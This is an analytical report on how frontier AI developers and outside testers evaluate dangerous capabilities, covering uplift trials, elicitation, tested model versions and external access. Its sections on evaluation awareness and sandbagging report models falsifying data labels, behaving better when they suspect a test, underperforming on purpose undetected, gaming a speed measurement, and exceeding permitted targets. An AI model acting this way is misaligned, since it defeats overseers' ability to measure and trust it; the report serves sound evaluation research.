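This comparison suits the company's aim of not adding risk beyond that of models already available. But it can't show how much either model helps someone who would otherwise have no model. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, many small increases in risk can add up without any trial detecting them.

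### Why high scores and modest uplift can coexist

The table sets these trials beside earlier ones listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Difference the model made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | None detected (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Three groups | None detected |
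| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Internet only | 2.53 times the score on a written plan |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet only | About 1.4 times the success per task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, new workflows | 20 PhDs | Internet only | About twice the score |
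| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, virus protocol | 12 with the model, 6 without | Internet only | Significantly better protocols, none complete |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 20 people | Kimi K3 | Not significant |

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The results in the table fit that pattern, although the trials differ too much in their participants, models and measures for their ratios to be compared directly. It is difficult to explain why models that outscored most virologists on questions in 2025 made so little difference in the laboratory that summer.

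Laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text conveys poorly, and this may explain part of the result. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But some of the failures were due to bad advice from the models. More than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, which requires careful handling and judgement by eye. People had much more trouble assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

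Novices may also use models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This counts against the idea that people just needed to use the models more, but it doesn't show how well they used them. The computer trial provides better evidence, since novices often did worse than the models they were consulting. People with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

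The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because the same generation of models had both the high scores and the small effect.

Small samples explain part of the disagreement, which may be narrower than it looks because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. A very large effect is harder to reconcile with the data. Most plausibly, the models of 2025 gave novices some help, novices failed to get all the help available, and question scores overstated how useful that help was in a laboratory. No comparable trial has tested the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far this is true of them.

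### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation with a trial in which the model tries to influence the participants. They talk with a chatbot, and researchers compare changes in their beliefs with a non-AI baseline. The Future of Life Institute reports that the largest effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro was an odds ratio of 3.6.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose that 20% of people change their belief without the model. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.90, which correspond to a probability of

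0.90 / (1 + 0.90) ≈ 47%.

The model would therefore change the minds of 2.4 times as many people, not 3.6 times. This multiple depends on the starting rate. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 5% to 16% and a rate of 50% to 78%.

The 3.6 figure probably overstates the typical effect because it is the highest of several noisy estimates, and the highest tends to be inflated by chance. Participants' changes in belief may also fade, and they don't necessarily lead to harmful behaviour. Still, the study measures an effect on real people, which a test that asks a grader how persuasive a text looks cannot do.

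### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on automated tests and on the nine biologists and two chemists it brought in, and ran no uplift trial. The experts found the model good at drawing together published work but weaker at tasks needing new approaches. It didn't anticipate problems, its protocols lacked depth, and it was overconfident about whether a synthesis would work. It needed heavy guidance from the experts to reach a catastrophic scenario.

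The experts who tested Mythos Preview noticed that its answers presented speculation as confidently as established facts and often used complicated methods over simple ones. A question set would miss most of these problems because it gives a confident guess the same mark as a well-founded answer.

Anthropic sets thresholds for the experts' scores on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier. For known weapons, it treats a median score of 2 as a meaningful signal. For novel weapons, the signal is a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. Mythos Preview's median score was 2, which met the threshold for known weapons.

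Such ratings have no control group, so experts have to imagine how well someone would do without the model. Experts also contribute to the plans they judge. In a separate exercise with Mythos Preview, ten PhD biologists without a weapons background failed to produce a credible plan, whereas experts working with the model consistently produced largely feasible ones. A plan's feasibility may therefore come more from the expert than from the model, so Anthropic gives more weight to the experts' ratings of uplift than to those of feasibility.

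Experts can also be too generous outside their own fields. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may miss errors in unfamiliar subjects. With so few experts, the result may depend on whom the developer invited.

### Surveys of a developer's own staff

Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the model fell short of the threshold for automated research. Of the 16 people surveyed, 11 thought replacement was unlikely even after three months of work on the model's tools. Three thought it was likely with that work, and two thought it was already possible.

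Anthropic contacted the five respondents who had given the more worrying answers, some of whom had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. Each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then reported the result as 0 of 16.

The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings, but Anthropic did not report asking the other 11 what they had meant, so any mistakenly reassuring answers would have stayed in the data. Employees may also find it awkward to defend an answer that could delay their employer's product.

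For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and did not follow up with them. One thought the company already had a replacement for a junior researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one within three months. These five of 18 are close to the initial five of 16 for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview was clearly more capable. A survey this small can't reliably detect such an improvement.

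Productivity estimates were even less consistent. Staff thought that Opus 4.6 had made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. These estimates were lower than in earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users, so the choice of respondents can change the result even for the same model.

Staff notice weaknesses that short tests miss. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work and to revise a plan after learning something new. When one user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. These examples show how a model with excellent scores can still be a poor researcher. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how common those weaknesses are.

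### Who reports uplift trials

Few developers publish uplift trials. In its July 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found a trial only from Anthropic. A year later it compared nine flagship models and found no trials for them. Anthropic had reported trials for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that year, but the Institute assessed Opus 4.7. The Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. Google DeepMind had cited early results from the Panoplia trial for Gemini 3 Pro, but its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention an uplift trial.

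Reflection AI has since added its small trial of Beam. The crop-disease exercise that Anthropic published in September was not an uplift trial, because it did not compare people with and without a model.

Developers have little obligation to do more. The European Union's code of practice lists uplift studies as just one example of a suitable method, so a company that signs it can use others instead.

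## Which version of the model was tested, and how fully

A test score measures one version of a model, run with particular settings, and the public often gets a different version or different settings. Developers go on training a model after the early tests, change its safeguards up to the day of release, and sell it with different amounts of thinking time. To apply a score to a product, readers need to know which version the testers used and how hard they worked to bring out its abilities.

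### From early checkpoint to finished product

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to strengthen safeguards before release. A high score at that stage is a useful warning, but a low score doesn't show that the finished model will lack the tested ability, because later training may add it.

Close to release, testers usually work with a launch candidate, the version the developer intends to publish unless the tests find a problem. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, Apollo had fast access and could see the model's reasoning. Apollo's results apply to the released model if OpenAI made only small changes after the tested version. OpenAI called that version representative, but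 outsiders cannot check this.

Testing a version that still refuses requests better shows what an ordinary user can get. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90% of them. It answered 99% of the safe prompts. Figures like these measure the safeguards and reveal little about how much biology the model knows.

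Testers need a helpful-only version of a model to find out what the model knows. This version shows roughly what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, but it may differ from the released model in other ways, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI acknowledges that refusals can make scores understate what its models can do. Its question-set scores for GPT-6 Astra evidently come from a version that refuses, since OpenAI also published a second set of scores that counts refusals as correct. On tacit knowledge, the two scores were 63% and 90%. SecureBio used a helpful-only version of the model, and scores from that version would have told readers more than such a wide range. Mowshowitz suspected that the few large gains in Astra's biology results came from the adjustment for refusals rather than from greater ability.

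Many models also have a mode that thinks for longer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, is GPT-5.5 allowed roughly ten times as much computation. A test at the ordinary setting understates what a paying customer can get. The highest setting overstates what most people see, but it is more relevant for dangerous capabilities because someone planning an attack can wait. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* reports capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to give an upper bound.

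A developer, or anyone else with enough access, can also train the model further on one kind of work, which is called task-specific fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned version shows how capable someone could make the model at that work. The results overstate what people can do with the general product, unless the developer sells the specialised version too.

A single set of outside results can mix several of these versions. SecureBio's knowledge scores for GPT-6 Astra come from a pre-release version that could refuse, although OpenAI had turned off its production filters. SecureBio used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it reached 83% of the published performance. Neither result describes what a ChatGPT user would experience. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio compared several safeguard configurations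 of one checkpoint, which makes it easier to separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards.

### What developers state about the version

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recorded whether each developer had released the version it last tested. The table shows those answers alongside the ones from the institute's late 2025 comparison, which noted them under biology and chemistry.

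| Developer | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Published results for the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Same version (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Same version (Claude Opus 4.7) | Detailed |
| OpenAI | Same version (GPT-5) | Same version (GPT-5.5) | Detailed |
| Meta | No statement (Llama 4) | Same version (Muse Spark) | Detailed |
| Z.ai | Same version (GLM-4.6) | Same version (GLM-5) | One hacking benchmark, unrelated to risk assessment |
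| Google DeepMind | No statement (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Described later changes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Relies partly on the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| xAI | Same version (Grok 4) | No statement (Grok 4.1) | Scores without risk ratings |
| DeepSeek | No statement (R1) | No statement (V4) | None |
| Alibaba | No statement (Qwen3-Max) | No statement (Qwen 3.5 Max) | None |
| Mistral | Not compared | No statement (Mistral Large 3) | None |

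Meta and xAI swapped places between the two comparisons. Meta began to confirm that it had tested the released version, and xAI stopped.

Z.ai's statement means little, because such statements are meant to show that published results apply to a product, and Z.ai published no results. The statement would be true whether a company had spent months testing its final model or had only asked it ten questions.

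Google DeepMind discloses that the tested and released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro were not identical. It also relies on its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for part of its account, so readers have to assume that the earlier methods still apply and that the later changes added no important ability. Both assumptions are reasonable for closely related models, and Anthropic used a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5.5. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also leave some room for error, though the least in cyber, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached an alert threshold and a small improvement would matter more.

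Developers change models without renaming them, so a true statement that the developer tested the released version can go out of date within weeks. In August 2026, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding and work products used the July version. OpenAI distinguished the two by month and rated the August version separately. As in July, it rated the model High in biology and cyber and below High in self-improvement.

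The GPT-6 family grew even faster. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and added an appendix on the smaller models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October with an update for both, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A specialised biology model came out on 30 October, and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Publishing a separate document for each release is good practice, but anyone who quotes a result for "GPT-6" has to work out which model it concerns.

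Scores for older models can also change from one card to the next. OpenAI warns that when a new card compares a model with its predecessors, the predecessors' scores may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Comparing models within one card is therefore more reliable than comparing headline scores across two cards.

### The argument for testing specialised versions

Most published scores describe general-purpose models. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that this leaves out the versions that matter most, because a model trained specifically for a dangerous task might do it much better than the general version. A company that never builds and tests such a version doesn't know how capable its model can become, so it underestimates the risk.

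One commenter on the essay, who had helped start work on dangerous capability evaluations in 2022, recalled thinking then that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of them. Colleagues had agreed that this would happen eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because people later build better scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and fine-tune the model in ways nobody had tried. The essay's author largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those. Future improvements are a reason to leave a margin below the threshold, but they don't excuse ignoring a stronger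 version that the company already has.

According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models. In the 2023 draft of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, without safeguards, to see the worst known case. The April 2025 framework narrowed this promise. It calls for tests on a model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. For closed models, OpenAI therefore no longer promises the test praised in the essay. Its model cards still cited the April 2025 framework in June 2026.

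Whether a developer can reasonably leave out fine-tuned versions depends on who could fine-tune the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, an ordinary user can't retrain it freely, and a helpful-only version with good tools is a fair approximation of the worst that a user could achieve. But a thief who copied the model's files could train it on anything, and some developers sell limited fine-tuning to customers. A developer that doesn't test fine-tuned versions is relying on its security and its controls over customers, and should say so when it reports the results.

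The argument is strongest for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them and the developer can't take them back. Testing also has to allow for methods that become public later. If a developer releases a model's weights without first giving it the best available training in long reasoning, others may add that training once they learn how, and the original scores will then be far too low.

Testing for the worst case has drawbacks, because the developer has to collect training material on dangerous work and create a model more hazardous than the one it plans to sell. This may be unnecessary if the general model is very weak in the area. It becomes easier to justify as a model approaches a threshold, because a modest gain from training could then change the rating.

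According to the essay, public reports did not make clear whether OpenAI had kept its original commitment. There has since been some evidence of follow-through. In 2025 OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become after hostile fine-tuning, and concluded that the model would stay below High. OpenAI has also published tests of the specialised biology models it sells.

### GPT-Rosalind

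GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI published a separate addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026. It tested the model with the four biology question sets it uses for the High rating and with four tests on predicting laboratory results, including the one on virus shells. The addendum also covered cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

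OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes its predecessor, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences. The card shows the effect of this specialisation by listing the model's results next to those of GPT-5.5. The table also includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a larger computing budget, and GPT-6 Astra, whose second figure again counts refusals as correct.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
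|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 48.4% or 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 63.3% or 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% | 41.4% or 45.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% or 63.1% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.8% | 13.6% | 16.5% | Test replaced |
| Protein binding | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% | Test replaced |

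Specialised training raised the score on TroubleshootingBench by about 9 points, while ten times the computing budget raised it by between 5 and 6. The specially trained model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, also beat the unadjusted score of GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model released three months later. A reader who knew only the GPT-5.5 result would have underestimated what OpenAI could already make from that model.

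Two things weaken this conclusion. The 9-point difference is smaller than the margin of error for comparing two scores on this set, which is about 11 points. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so some of the gain may come from answering questions that GPT-5.5 declined. Refusals can change scores by this much. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score on tacit knowledge is 15 points below GPT-5.5's, although the newer model is unlikely to know less.

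OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. In OpenAI's figures, the model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design, but the gaps of about one question in 108 and one task in 550 are too small to be meaningful.

GPT-Rosalind doesn't settle the question the essay raised, because a worst-case test would train a model for the dangerous task itself. GPT-Rosalind is a useful specialised product that OpenAI did not specifically train on virology or on creating biological threats, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on virology. No single version was the most capable on every test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led the GPT-5.5 family on TroubleshootingBench, and GPT-5.5 Pro led on virology. OpenAI gave no results for the specialised model with the larger budget, which might have beaten both.

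The gains were similar on the useful work that OpenAI trained the model for. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about the outcomes of real laboratory procedures, and 63.4% against 58.8% on expert-judged research tasks. It gained less than 3 points on medicinal chemistry and genomics, so extra training in a field evidently doesn't always produce a large improvement.

OpenAI didn't repeat every test. It reused GPT-5.5's rating for AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the added biology data was irrelevant to that capability. This is reasonable, but it means the rating is only as reliable as the earlier one.

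A specialised model's test scores matter more for safety when the model has fewer safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse requests that would clearly help someone make a biological weapon, but did not use the automated real-time blocking that protects its flagship models. It relied mainly on vetting customers, who had to show that they did legitimate research and could control who used the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, all eligible organisations will keep getting the newest models in the series. Tests of ChatGPT with its filters on therefore reveal little about what these customers can do with GPT-Rosalind.

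### What developers disclose about elicitation

Even the right version of a model can do well or badly depending on its tools, instructions and budget. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed the most about these choices. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it described the computing environment, tools, agent software, and use of helpful-only versions and an extended thinking mode. On AI research tasks it also varied prompt length and included worked examples. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still counted strong elicitation among Anthropic's merits.

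OpenAI reported that it ran GPT-5 at the maximum verbosity it had trained into the model, and described the tools and hardware for its agent tests. Its 2026 system cards include more detail about effort. For ExploitGym, for example, OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's success rate against the number of tokens the model used, up to a fixed cap. A curve like this is more useful than a list of settings because it shows whether success is still rising at the cap. If it is, the test has not found the limit of the agent's ability.

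Google DeepMind disclosed a good deal about its agent tests but less about its biology tests. For biology, the Institute's summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists scoring methods and baselines but no elicitation set-up. For AI research, the company used METR's agent software with minimal adjustment and left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because of security concerns about internet access. Using the software almost unchanged makes the scores easier to compare with others' results, but a team that spent a month adapting it to Gemini might have got higher scores.

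xAI described the software it used for Grok 4's cyber tests and gave nothing comparable for biology. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentioned threat modelling and how the company built its cyber challenges, without saying how it got the best performance from the model. Meta did better with Muse Spark, for which it tested a helpful-only version. The Institute found nothing on elicitation from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba in 2025.

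Critics say that weak elicitation makes dangerous models look safe. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the effect on its results was small. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world. To address the problem, Google DeepMind aimed in its original framework to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with warning levels low enough to cover the interval between tests.

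A margin of this kind works if the developer knows roughly how much ability its tests have missed. For question sets, the GPT-5.5 figures suggest that extra thinking makes only a modest difference, since ten times the budget changed scores by between −0.6 and +5.5 points. For agents, the UK AI Security Institute found that the budget can change the apparent difficulty of the tasks a model can solve. One margin is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of test. The European Union's code of practice also requires its signatories to do elicitation, but this requirement does not show how much ability the tests still miss.

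Small details of a task can matter more than the budget. In the protein binding test, OpenAI doesn't tell the model that exactly one of the five candidates is correct, and it scores the model by pass@4. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the model selects the right protein and no others. Someone choosing at random among all 32 possible selections would succeed on at least one of four attempts with probability

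1 − (31/32)^4 ≈ 12%.

Someone who knew that exactly one protein was right, and guessed, would succeed with probability

1 − (4/5)^4 ≈ 59%.

One piece of information would take a pure guesser past the 50% that OpenAI had set as its level of concern. All three GPT-5.5 versions scored below a guesser without that information, so their low scores may reflect how they handled an open-ended instruction more than what they understood about proteins.

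### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Better tools and longer thinking bring out a model's full ability only if the model tries. Many question sets are obviously exams, and a model can recognise this and still do its best. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, lowers a capability score only if the model also underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluation awareness distorts tests of behaviour more easily, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

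OpenAI makes a related distinction between "verbalized metagaming" and oversight gaming. A model engages in verbalized metagaming when its written reasoning turns to how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and in oversight gaming when it then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the purpose of the test. Only oversight gaming makes the test result misleading, but verbalized metagaming is much easier to count.

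In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model often stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Across Apollo's tests, Astra did this in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest effort.

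These percentages count only cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Astra often writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may recognise tests more often than the figures suggest. At the highest effort, the model has more room to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway, so the increase from 41.1% to 50.6% is not clear evidence that more thinking makes it better at spotting tests. If it does, developers would have to choose between the setting that best brings out the model's abilities and one at which it is more likely to behave naturally.

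After GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of test awareness, Mowshowitz argued that GPT-6 Astra had already recognised tests without saying so, and that future versions would always recognise them unless OpenAI changed course. This is a sensible working assumption when judging a behavioural test, though the published rates don't establish it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, in about 13% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. Anthropic responded by filtering out unrealistic scenarios and studying the model's internal activity to look for recognition that the model doesn't write down. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests, so its good behaviour in those tests had evidently depended partly on its suspicion.

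A model can act badly when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one, so a model that too readily assumes it is being tested could be dangerous in real use. The UK AI Security Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted targets.

The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is more about whether models can do it than whether they tend to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed without being detected when testers told it to. So if monitors found no sandbagging in its biology or cyber tests, that is weak evidence that it didn't hold back.

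Mowshowitz's worry about GPT-6.2's slightly lower biology scores came more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores themselves. The other results give little support for widespread sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on SecureBio's virology questions and solved Zero Energy in every run, which would be unlikely if it were hiding its dangerous abilities. Sandbagging in one field is harder to rule out, because refusals, chance and changes in training can all cause the same small drop in scores.

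Repeated attempts offer some protection. Suppose that a model could solve a task 90% of the time but deliberately fails half its runs. Its success rate on single attempts would be 45%, half its true rate. Over four attempts, however, it would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.55^4 ≈ 91%,

so testers who looked at the best of four would still see that it could do the task. Repetition doesn't help if the model fails every time.

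Developers therefore need other ways to detect deliberate failure. They can read the model's reasoning, compare the helpful-only version with the final one, and look for scores that don't fit the model's performance on related work. OpenAI warns that actions alone often can't show whether a model failed on purpose, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake. Fine-tuning that rewards success on a task also makes it harder for a model to keep failing on purpose, so a large jump in its score after a little training would be a reason to distrust the original result.

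Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. GPT-6 Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and it has more control over what it does write. OpenAI is studying alternatives, including monitors that use a model's internal activity. It has promised not to accept further losses in its ability to monitor models beyond a limit, which it did not specify at the time, unless it finds new ways to show that the models are aligned.

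## Tests by government institutes and independent organisations

Outsiders can check a developer's claims by running their own tests on the model, or by reviewing the developer's tests and reasoning to judge whether its conclusions follow. Outside tests can reveal an ability or a fault that the developer missed, but they rarely settle how much risk a release carries, because that also depends on monitoring, security and internal data that testers don't usually see. Reviewers may see all of that, but they have to rely on what the developer shares.

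Outside tests are far more common than commissioned outside reviews, which the Future of Life Institute counts separately. In July 2026, it found no such review for any of the nine flagship models it compared.

### Who tests what

Six organisations appear repeatedly in published outside work on dangerous capabilities.

| Organisation | What it is | Main subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government institute | Cyber, biology and chemistry, loss of control | Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into |
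| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models | Tests of DeepSeek's models |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology and the safeguards around it | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Irregular | Security company | Hacking | GPT-6 Astra |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Deception and covert misbehaviour | GPT-6 Astra |
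| METR | Nonprofit | Long tasks by agents, AI research, reviews of risk reports | Claude Mythos 5 |

None of the four private organisations specialises in chemical or radiological weapons, so outside testing has much the same gap as the developers' own.

Governments can act against a model they consider dangerous, while private testers can only report their concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, using an export-control directive and citing national security.

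Even specialist evaluators can lack tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. An upper bound requires tasks that the model fails because they are too difficult. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set a bound without building harder ones.

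METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results fitted the existing trend, and the model made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. But Anthropic gave METR little extra information, and METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

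### Access, time and the right to publish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets testers fine-tune the model. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information would meet the code's notion of best practice, and that the state of the art is now grey-box access with substantial information.

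Deeper access can make a test much more efficient. Suppose that a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. To measure this to within 5 percentage points, a tester who sees only the answers needs about

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

attempts. A tester who can read the model's probabilities gets the figure from one query, at least if the model answers without reasoning first.

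Time matters most for rare behaviour. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run the model only 100 times, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no falsification at all would have been

(1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 84%.

Testers often get only a few days with a model. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Charnock and colleagues note that both Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had longer with Claude Opus 5.5, at ten business days.

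The table gives one example of recent terms for each of the four developers that have reported the most about outside access.

| Developer | Outsider and access | Period | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SecureBio: versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards | 22 days from first access to release | SecureBio published its own report |
| Anthropic | METR: the private risk report and extensive internal data | Review published in November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
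| Google DeepMind | METR: the most capable internal models and non-public information | February to March 2026 | The company approved what METR could disclose |
| Meta | METR: the same as for Google DeepMind | February to March 2026 | The same as for Google DeepMind |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside four companies. The other two were OpenAI and Anthropic. The pilot shows that rival companies will give the same outsider access to unreleased models. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Such statements are valuable because readers can learn whether a redaction matters without seeing what was redacted.

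Testers who depend on a developer for income can be biased in its favour. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. It also reviews their publications for confidential information and factual accuracy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Making payment independent of results removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but testers may still want to please it so that they are invited back.

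The developer writes the system card and decides how it describes outside findings. Readers can check that description only if the outside evaluator publishes its own account. METR published one for Opus 5.5, which is how readers know that its work was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

Giving outside testers wider access has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can fine-tune a model or inspect its filters learn things that would help an attacker if they leaked, and that an evaluator who works with several companies may carry knowledge between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Other industries handle similar problems with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. AI companies could control access in the same ways, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse it.

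### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of an outside test that changed a model before its release:

- **26 October 2026:** SecureBio gained access.
- **30 October:** It gave OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** It received updated versions that were candidates for release.
- **13 November:** It delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.
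- **2 December:** SecureBio published a summary.

SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology but saw no distinct jump from earlier models. A version without safeguards was asked to rebuild published biological AI tools, and its rebuilt tools reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the task.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. The most important finding was that the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on a test related to the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them even with the filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

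Ordinary users and outsiders testing the public product would therefore not have noticed the fault. It would have mattered if someone got past the filters or if OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio found the fault because it had a version with the filters disabled. OpenAI had time to respond because the preliminary findings arrived 18 days before release. The final report arrived with only a weekend and one working day left.

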